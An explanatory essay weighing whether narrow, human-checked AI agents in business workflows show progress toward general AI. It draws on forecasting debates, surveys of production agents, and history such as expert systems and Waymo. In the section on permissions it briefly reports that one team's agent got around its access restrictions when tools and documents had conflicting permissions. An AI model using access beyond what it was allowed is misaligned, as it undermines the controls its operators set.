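# Whether AI agents deployed on bounded workflows are evidence of progress toward general AI

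## Bounded agents, general capability and the dispute between forecasters

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that has tools and may take several steps toward a goal. Companies mostly give agents narrow jobs, with one kind of task, a handful of tools, and a few steps before a person checks the result. Some forecasters take the spread of these agents as a sign that general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking work people do, is a few years off. Others largely agree about what today's agents do but conclude that general AI is a decade or several decades off.

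### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The model reads the message, calls a tool that looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy in its instructions, calls a second tool that issues the refund, and writes a reply. The shop has capped refunds at $100, so if the kettle had cost $140, the refund tool would have rejected the request and the case would have gone to an employee.

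The shop is invented, but the design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes sample code for an order agent with separate tools for tracking orders and starting refunds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists customer support as one of the two most promising uses from the company's work with customers.

The shop's agent does a *bounded workflow*: people fixed the task, the tools, the permitted actions and the stopping points in advance. Inside those edges the model still picks which tool to call and when. (Anthropic uses the words differently. It reserves "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the sequence of steps, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. A bounded workflow can contain either, since what matters for the forecasting dispute is who sets the edges of the job.)

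The $100 cap is a *guardrail*, a restriction that people place around a model. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change records or only read them, whether the company can reverse the action, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a pause. If a person has to act before the run continues, there is a *human in the loop*. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the model proposes cancelling an order, and the software pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation.

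Not everyone would call a refund bot an agent. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses a stricter definition, closer to an employee or intern whom a firm would hire. Karpathy thinks the "year of agents" will more likely take a decade. Someone who counts refund bots as agents will say that agents have already arrived, but may disagree with Karpathy only about the definition.

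### What general capability demands

General AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on around 2000 among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single-purpose systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Researchers have never agreed on its meaning, and some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, deny that general intelligence exists. Three definitions show how much the assessment of bounded agents depends on which meaning is used.

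*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known for its "Levels of AGI", distinguishes performance, generality and autonomy, which people often conflate in everyday talk. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that level, including learning new skills. Deep Blue therefore rates very high on performance but counts as narrow. Autonomy is how much control people hand over to the system. Morris and colleagues hold that better models "unlock" higher autonomy without determining it, since people might build an AGI and decide not to let it run on its own. They also hold that a system qualifies as AGI by what it can do, whether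 or not anyone deploys it.

The refund agent's small job and limited autonomy may reflect the shop's choices, and the same model could be writing software for another customer. A narrow deployment shows the least a model can do, in this case handle refunds, but not the most it can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality for agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent definitions, they object that the scheme by Morris and colleagues recognises only "narrow" and "general". Morris and colleagues also don't settle which tasks belong on the test, or what share of them a system must pass.

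In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues note that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A model with a low score might still perform well on a bounded workflow such as handling refunds.

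In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) uses a more economic measure, loosely defining AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He holds that a job consists largely of things a worker learns while doing it, and that no predefined set of skills will automate even one job. Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally, so a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90% on their scale. By Patel's argument, that system might not replace a single employee.

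Patel also infers the models' capability from how much firms pay for them. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that firms would be paying trillions for models that could do the same work. Morris and colleagues would dispute this inference, because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. Patel replies that companies hire new people all the time, and that AI workers who matched people would be easier to hire. Slow adoption is evidence about the models' capability only if Patel is right.

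From here on, *general capability* means the ability to do most cognitive work that people do, including work nobody specifically prepared the system for. This definition is close to Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" and covers what a system can do, whether or not it has been deployed. The second half keeps Patel's point about new work but omits his 95% threshold.

Deployment can inform a judgement about general capability, but only indirectly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the "Levels" paper, proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties and comparing their results with those of a broad sample of adults. It adds that these tests are no substitute for trying a system on the workflow where a company will use it. The cognitive tests help to explain failures, while workflow trials guide decisions about deployment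 and help to predict economic effects. Inferring general capability from an agent's performance at a refund desk therefore means using workflow evidence to answer a question that the cognitive tests are meant to address.

### Two readings of the same agents

A *short timeline* is a forecast that general capability will arrive within a few years, and a *long timeline* is a forecast that it will take a decade or several decades.

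Forecasters with short timelines see bounded agents as an early and tightly restricted use of models that are already fairly general. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this case. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years. It thinks that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption, and that people fit language models into their work easily because the models are so general. For example, a hospital that wanted a specialised tool for predicting sepsis had to hold long meetings, pay a supplier millions of dollars, hire IT experts and send its doctors to training sessions. ChatGPT mostly avoided these steps, and in one study 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In this forecast, the adopters who matter most are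 the AI companies themselves. The shop's $100 cap therefore matters little, because an AI laboratory that wants its next model sooner need not be held back by the concerns of a cautious retailer.

Forecasters with long timelines point to the work that agents still leave to people. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He rates the models 5 out of 10 at jobs like tidying a transcript. He still pays a person to do this work because the person learns his preferences, which the model loses when the session ends. If progress stopped, he wrote, machines would take over many tasks but less than a quarter of white-collar employment. On this view, companies use agents for refunds because that work can be fully specified in advance. More refund agents would then mean that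 firms had found more such work, and would be little evidence that agents could do other kinds.

In that essay, though, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also forecast slow change, but for a different reason. A guide in their newsletter of the same name explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, because the obstacles lie in how people and institutions adopt the technology. Patel calls that sort of explanation "cope". There are therefore at least two possible explanations for a world with many bounded agents and few transformed firms, and only Patel's requires the models to lack something important.

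### When both forecasts predict the same thing

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first forecast is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first forecast against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a forecaster considers a short and a long timeline equally likely, and each makes it about 90% likely that companies in 2026 mostly run bounded agents. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so seeing the agents should leave the forecaster at even odds. If the observation were only 85% likely on the short timeline, confidence in that timeline would fall from 50% to just under 49%. An observation that was 60% likely on one timeline and 20% likely on the other would raise confidence in the first from 50% to 75%.

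Each camp in the first case predicted the agents and may feel confirmed by them. But because both made the same prediction, the agents are not evidence for one forecast over the other.

Those percentages are made up, but there is unusually direct evidence that real forecasters overlap that much. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop whose participants included authors from both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, describes what they found instead. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen represent the fast scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor represent the slow one. The researcher Nicholas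 Carlini wrote the first draft.

The joint article defines *strong AGI* as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. This requires much more than general capability. Until such systems exist, the article's signatories, who come from both sides of the dispute, all expect AI to work mostly as a tool that cannot operate alone for long periods. They expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build the infrastructure and workflows around them. That describes the refund agent's situation rather well.

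Both sides also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, perhaps even the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system handles novelty. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Record benchmark scores would therefore do little to settle their dispute, because the slow camp also considers such scores possible.

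Even the two camps' dates overlap more than their reputations suggest. All the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors thought so "only barely". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, each later than his median when they published their scenario that April.

Five forecasters and a mediator are a small sample, and people who agree to write a joint statement are presumably inclined to find common ground. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* forecasters add that AI may stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives. The forecasts should therefore begin to diverge earlier than the headline agreement implies, and the ratio should then no longer be 1.

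Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* on several points. They doubt that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness, but considers it smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as real evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. It expects failures like the flight-booking one to disappear plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. They also think that nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because building it requires feedback from the real world, which comes only as fast as real events happen.

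### Facts that could separate the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should move people toward or away from their view. This is consistent with their theory, but it invites the complaint that nothing would count against it. They do, however, plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating agents, into a warning system that detects when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in the world. They say that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. The joint article also calls for metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance.

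The fact that companies run bounded agents is too broad to help decide between the two forecasts, but more detailed facts about those agents might be far more probable under one forecast than the other.

The shop's cap on refunds is evidence about the model's ability if the model makes expensive mistakes on larger refunds. But if the finance department would refuse a higher cap whatever the error rate, the cap only reflects the department's policy, and the model may be much more capable than its current task requires.

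*Transfer* occurs when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. If training a model on refunds also made it good at insurance claims, that would be stronger evidence for a short timeline than another thousand refund agents. Agents that developers had to prepare separately for each line of work would not be evidence of transfer, however many there were.

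An agent may do most of the tasks in a job without doing the whole job. For example, it could close most of a shop's customer service tickets, but the person who used to answer them may also have noticed that all the broken kettles came from one warehouse and known whom to call about it.

Deploying agents may also help AI companies develop better ones. Refund agents bring in revenue, and perhaps training data. Agents that write code inside an AI company might speed up the development of their own successors, which is the step the fast forecast depends on most. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower progress, concede in a passage that Asterisk reprints that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

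## How deployed agents are built and limited

A limit like the shop's $100 refund cap could sit in the model itself, its instructions, its tools, or a rule that sends the case to a person. To find out where real teams put their limits, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents between April and November 2025. Their main results use the interviews and the 86 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot.

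### An insurance-approval agent

Before some treatments, a clinic has to get the patient's insurer to approve the cost. One of the interviewed teams, which Pan and colleagues label C01, built an agent that prepares the approval requests for clinicians. The agent always performs three subtasks in the same order, first looking up what the patient's insurance covers, then reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifying risks.

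The model works by itself within each subtask. It might decide which part of a long medical record to read first. But people chose the three subtasks, and the model can't drop one or set itself a different goal.

A language model acting as a judge then gives each answer a confidence score. Answers with low scores go to human experts, who also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones to find wrong answers that scored well.

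Suppose the team instead gave the same model the patient's file, a web browser and an email account, and told it to get the treatment approved. The model would have to plan the work, decide when it had enough evidence and choose whom to contact. The agent's record on its three subtasks doesn't show how well the model would do these things, because the team never asks it to do them.

### The parts of a production agent

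Most of the other agents in the study have a similar structure, although some of the figures come from very few people.

| Part of the agent | Most common arrangement | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proprietary frontier model (17 of 20) | Interviews |
| Further training of the model | None (14 of 20) | Interviews |
| Instructions | Written by hand, sometimes with a model's help (79%) | 53 survey responses |
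| Order of steps | Workflow defined in advance (16 of 20) | Interviews |
| Steps before a person must act | At most 10 (68%), under 5 (47%) | 60 survey responses |
| Checks on quality | Human evaluation (74%) | 31 survey responses |

Proprietary frontier models are among the strongest models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to. Ten teams named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's o3. Teams mostly tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best, because running the model cost little compared with the doctors' or senior engineers' time it saved. The three teams that used open-source models had special reasons, such as very high volumes of work or rules against sending data outside the company.

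Teams specialised their agents mainly through written instructions and ordinary software, and usually left the model unchanged. Five of the 20 teams fine-tuned a model on examples from their own field, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, for scientific research. Two teams said the models already did what their task required.

In a sample of 33 agents, half had instructions of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but about one in eight had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the long instructions grew over time as teams added guardrails, company policies and exceptions.

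Permissions are one of the main limits on deployed agents. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One such agent investigates failures in a company's computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. One of these agents updates old code. It makes and tests its changes in the copy, and the code reaches the live system only after software has verified it. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

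Some of the predefined workflows have more than 20 subtasks. *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, The Decoder's article on an earlier version of the study, also describes "router" agents that pass each request to a specialised agent, and pairs in which one agent writes an answer and another checks it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

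### What the step count measures

The figure of 10 steps reflects how the systems are set up and does not measure how long the models could work unaided. The survey asked how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously until user input is required". A system would fall in the lowest group if its designers required approval after every third step, even if the model could have continued for hours.

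A step could also be anything from a quick database lookup to a run of a large program, so two agents with the same step limit may do very different amounts of work between checks. In the survey, a "user" could be another piece of software, although only about 8% of the deployed agents mainly served software.

When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems, for a total of 89, the typical number of steps rose. They conclude that teams give agents more autonomy while exploring and reduce it before release. That fits the interviews, but the survey didn't follow individual agents from prototype to production. The prototypes with long runs may have been different kinds of projects, some of them never meant for release.

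The abstract says that 74% of these teams "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so the figure shows only that about 23 of 31 included human checks among their methods. Some of those checks happen during development, when an expert grades trial answers. Only the checks in live use, when an engineer decides whether to carry out the agent's recommendation, limit what the agent can do on a given day.

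### Why teams keep the limits

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does a task correctly over repeated runs and changed conditions. Pan and colleagues call it the top challenge in developing agents, but the survey evidence for this is limited. Of 29 respondents, 11 ranked "core technical performance" first, and that option combined reliability with scalability, speed and the use of computing resources. Still, far fewer ranked any other option first, and the interviews give more detail about what goes wrong.

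Many teams can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Code is the exception, because a programmer can compile and test it within minutes. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Public test sets rarely cover such work, and teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling their own examples. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, or comparing two versions.

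Several teams also found that agents were less accurate on more complex tasks, especially those that combined different kinds of data. Others struggled to connect agents to old company systems with their own security and compliance rules, and had to remove functions or deploy the agent more narrowly. A better model would help with the complex tasks, but it would help much less when the security department won't give the agent access to a 20-year-old claims database.

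Human checks are also fairly easy to accommodate in these settings, because nobody needs an immediate response. In a sample of 53 deployed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams said that even at that speed the agents were about ten times faster than people. If a task used to take a nurse an afternoon, the clinic still saves most of that time even if the nurse spends five minutes reviewing the agent's result.

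### When a better model breaks the agent

Pan and colleagues found that replacing the model in a deployed agent with a newer one can cause problems, so deployed agents may not improve as frontier models do. A team writes its instructions, software and tests around the behavior of a particular model, and a newer one may behave differently. For example, if the next program in the chain expects only "approved" or "denied", a model that starts with an explanation could stop the whole process, even if its decisions are better.

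Some teams therefore keep old models running beside new ones. Pan and colleagues give only one example, a team whose agent assists with software development from start to finish, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But concern about it was also one reason teams avoided fine-tuning, which they would have to pay for again with every new model.

Developers have to rebuild and retest an agent before moving it to a newer model, so a deployed agent may run on a model that is no longer the best available. Its performance may then be weak evidence of what newer models can do. The need for this work also counts against a simple version of the short-timeline view, in which better models turn directly into better agents.

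### How far the study can be trusted

Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and events for agent builders, several of them connected with Berkeley, where many of the researchers work. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the systems. Every question was optional, so of the 86 systems in the sample, only 60 have answers about step count and 29 about challenges.

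Even with a random sample of 60 systems, a reported 68% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 56% to 80%. This sample was not random, so the uncertainty is larger. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as precise estimates of how common each practice is.

*Measuring Agents in Production* shows that agents which reached users tend to be simple, but it didn't compare how well simple and complex agents performed. It therefore can't support the stronger claim, made in a plain-language summary of the paper on the ICML conference website, that "the best agents are deliberately simple".

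The study's age also limits its use today, because the teams were choosing among models from mid-2025. Even if those models couldn't be trusted for more than ten steps, later models might not have the same limit.

### Whether the limits loosened in 2026

For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where employees use AI tools privately, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at Level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as code review. One was at Level 3, where several agents pass work among themselves under human direction. None had reached Level 4, where agents build complete software from a general description.

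Four of the 12 had experimental agents that went beyond what they used in production. At one company under safety regulation, a group of agents could break down the ways a product might malfunction, assess how severe each would be and draw up a table of requirements. The company couldn't use it for safety work because the rules require documented limits on how a tool behaves, and nobody could supply them for a system whose output varies. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this a "capability–deployment verification gap", meaning that the system seems able to do the work but the company has no accepted way to show that the work is right. People therefore have to review the work, which becomes a bottleneck as the agents produce more. At another company, the agents lacked information that developers had, which one participant called an "unfair comparison".

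*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyses 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and AI models into automated sequences. The model is usually in the middle of a larger process. In one template, Claude extracts the amounts from the text of an invoice. Ordinary code then repairs the format, checks for duplicates and compares the result with a database, and a person decides the ambiguous cases.

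In 42% of the templates, the model's output passed through software logic of this kind before triggering an outside action, such as sending a message. In another 27%, the output triggered the action directly. Only 167 templates, or 2.8%, had an explicit human approval step.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues. Public templates are often demonstrations, and a company may add its own approval step before using one. A template that only saves an email as a draft also leaves a person to decide whether to send it, even though the template contains no approval step. The templates show that software can limit an agent to a narrow task without human supervision, but not that companies have stopped supervising their agents.

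*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of a single company, comes closer to counting steps. It tracked how a system called Zafin AIOS was used to make requested changes to two financial software platforms. Requests took a median of five cycles, counting both the system's and people's, and people had to steer or correct the work a median of two times per request. Requests averaged 6.7 cycles and 3 interventions on one platform, and 9.4 cycles and 2.6 interventions on the other. The number of cycles between interventions therefore varied with the work, even though the system was the same.

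None of these 2026 studies included Pan and colleagues' question about steps, so they can't show whether the typical limit has changed. They do show that bounded designs with human review were still common.

Research agents ran for much longer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours to produce a draft paper, without receiving research advice or asking for permission. The person in charge only supplied an access key and opened a terminal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents also handled all the engineering with only logistical help, though human experts criticised their conclusions. Finishing a draft is a much lower standard than judging an insurance claim correctly, but these runs rule out the idea that the ten-step limit exists because agents in general can't work for longer.

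### The model and the system around it

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show how much an agent's autonomy can vary with its design alone. In their example, a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the request, model and tools stay the same at every level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the research, consulting the user along the way. At the highest level, the user only observes.

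High autonomy doesn't prove much about an agent's capability either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision. For this reason, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for how organisations should govern agents, rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do.

Commercial products show the same separation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents. Thirteen were business platforms, where a customer typically places an agent inside one step of a larger workflow. Others, such as Claude Code, can carry out a wide range of tasks on a computer. Nearly all of the 30 depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Claude models both read the invoices in the n8n template and run Claude Code, so the difference between those two agents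 lies mostly outside the model.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tested leading models on realistic workplace tasks, argues that the weaknesses it found help to explain why companies keep agents bounded, since the models weren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long. On this reading, the limits are external to the model, but companies impose them because of the model's failings.

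The interviews partly support this reading. Pan and colleagues cite 12 cases to show how reliability problems arise. In five, correctness fell as tasks grew more complex, which is a weakness of the agent and probably of its model. They cite the other seven only for missing tests or old company systems. Better models would ease some of those problems too, because a team needs fewer tests for a system that rarely fails, but wouldn't remove them.

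The narrow limits on deployed agents, like the shop's refund cap, therefore don't directly show what their models can do. A team may limit an agent to ten steps because the model usually goes wrong by the fifteenth, or only because nobody could check whether the result of a longer run was correct. Data on how often reviewers reject or correct the agent's work would help distinguish these cases, but Pan and colleagues don't report it.

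## What success on narrow tasks says about general ability

If reviewers found that the online shop's refund agent almost never made a mistake, the shop could raise the $100 cap, but it still wouldn't know whether the same model could manage the warehouse or negotiate with suppliers. For more than fifty years, critics of AI research have argued that success on a narrow task is not evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Their argument fit the programs of their time well, but it fits language models less well because one model now does many kinds of work.

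### The first-step fallacy

In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that translation centres where computers did some of the work would save human translators a good deal of time. He thought nobody had built such centres partly because his colleagues in machine translation were too attached to their "pet idea" of translation without people.

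Bar-Hillel's best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a child who has found his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no realistic way to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind that a translator uses.

In a talk to AI researchers, quoted by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time and then assume that only technical work remains. He thought that going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a good one. The mistake became known as the *first-step fallacy*.

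Bar-Hillel's complaint was about how far the first step was from the goal, but he allowed that it might at least be in the right direction. Dreyfus called him "too generous" and held that nobody should call something a first step without a reason to think that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal.

One of Dreyfus's examples was a program by Thomas Evans that solved the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests, where figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of several others. The program worked from exact measurements and searched for rules that turned one figure into another. Dreyfus quotes the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim, who said that people instead notice the overall arrangement first and mostly ignore the measurements. If Arnheim was right, improving Evans's program would never have made it reason as people do, however many puzzles it solved.

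The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had already defended such programs. He conceded that each had a narrow range, but considered them steps toward general ways of handling knowledge. Dreyfus replied that five years had passed without any of the promised generalisations, and that the programs might even lead away from them.

Bar-Hillel's version of the objection applies if the refund agent handles 80% of cases correctly, because the last 20% may take far more work than the first 80%. It barely applies if the agent handles 99.9% correctly, but Dreyfus's version still does, because the method that works for refunds may not work for other tasks.

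*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies Dreyfus's version of the argument to modern AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any improvement on a task brings the field closer to general AI. She repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said such claims were like crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress toward a moon landing. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is what AI is missing.

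Mitchell names three systems that people had called first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it did not lead to a general system. In the five years since Mitchell wrote, however, OpenAI has followed GPT-3 with larger models of the same family, which now write software, answer customers' questions and draft research papers. Current language models also correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in "The box was in the pen."

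This doesn't refute the objection, which is about what an early success proves. Someone who predicted in 2020 that GPT-3 would lead to much more general models was right, but may not have had good reasons. It does show that the objection doesn't help forecasters predict which narrow successes will lead further. As a forecast, "this is only a first step" would have been right about Deep Blue but misleading about GPT-3.

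Narrow projects can also contribute to progress toward general AI without becoming general themselves. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Scientific American that many of the field's narrow goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Researchers used techniques from chess and draughts programs in later work, even though the programs themselves did not transfer to other tasks.

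### Expert systems

Earlier narrow systems faced the objection even when they succeeded commercially. In the 1980s, companies bought *expert systems*, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. One of the most successful was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its VAX computers. If a customer ordered a processor, some memory and several disk drives, for example, XCON worked out which cabinets, cables and other parts the order also needed and how they fitted together. It had thousands of rules, and the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year.

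A rule about how many circuit boards fit in a cabinet is no use for assessing an insurance claim. Other companies could reuse the software that applied the rules, but they had to interview new specialists and write new rules for each new field, so a tenth expert system took roughly the same kind of work as the first.

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) explains why developers built the systems this way. Earlier AI programs had tended to fail on cases their programmers hadn't foreseen, apparently because the programs lacked some piece of knowledge. Some researchers responded by trying to write down all of common sense, which led to the CYC project. The builders of expert systems instead narrowed the domain until they could make all the relevant knowledge explicit.

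XCON thus worked largely because its job was narrow, which also meant that it lacked whatever it would have needed for other jobs. Mitchell adds that the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense without noticing, so that common sense never got into the programs. An engineer configuring a computer would question an order for 4,000 disk drives and one keyboard, but probably wouldn't think to mention this in an interview. Expert systems were *brittle*, meaning they often failed in situations their builders hadn't planned for.

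Expert systems were part of a boom that also included large government programmes in Japan and the United States. By the late 1980s, hopes had collapsed and funding had fallen in what researchers call an "AI winter". When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Much earlier, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Dreyfus had written in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the field kept going through "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

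The number of expert systems was growing rapidly in 1985. That growth was good evidence that many firms had work that specialists could reduce to rules, but it was hardly evidence of progress toward general AI, because building one system did not make it much easier to build the next in a different field.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars fit the sceptics' account less well. Mitchell opens her 2021 paper with forecasts about them that had all failed by then. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted in a headline that its readers would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. The next year, *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year.

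Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since built a large service by adding one bounded area after another. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and its markets from a few to 15 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

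The latest figures are harder to interpret. Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in late March 2026 and was still reporting "over half a million" on November 17. Yet FutureSearch calculated that its cars' driverless mileage rose by about half, from roughly 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by November 24. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state data and finds that nearly half the miles carry no passenger.

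California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the same data. If the state and the company count the same kind of ride, California accounts for up to about 70% of the half million weekly rides. The service is less evenly spread than a map of its 15 markets makes it look.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated intrusions into construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market that had them. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Within days the company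 had also filed two safety recalls, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

Sceptics can point out that this was one of the best-funded narrow projects in AI, and that its cars still had trouble with situations most drivers would recognise at once. It succeeded years later than forecast and only at driving, so half a million rides a week are not evidence of whether the software could do a different job.

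Forecasters with short timelines can answer that the missed dates were a poor guide to later progress. Anyone who concluded in 2021 that robotaxis would remain demonstrations was proved wrong within a few years, and rides then grew tenfold in less than two years. Waymo has also opened in so many cities that it probably did not rebuild its system for each one, the way makers of expert systems had to rebuild theirs for each field. Data on how much mapping, testing and retraining each new city required would show how much of the skill carried over. If the tenth city took a small fraction of the work of the first, the system had learned a good deal about driving in general.

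Even this would be general ability only at driving. A company could in principle add areas until it had covered every road in the country, because somebody has already mapped the roads. Nobody has a comparable map of cognitive work, so a firm that keeps adding workflows can't easily tell what share of that work remains.

### One model behind many agents

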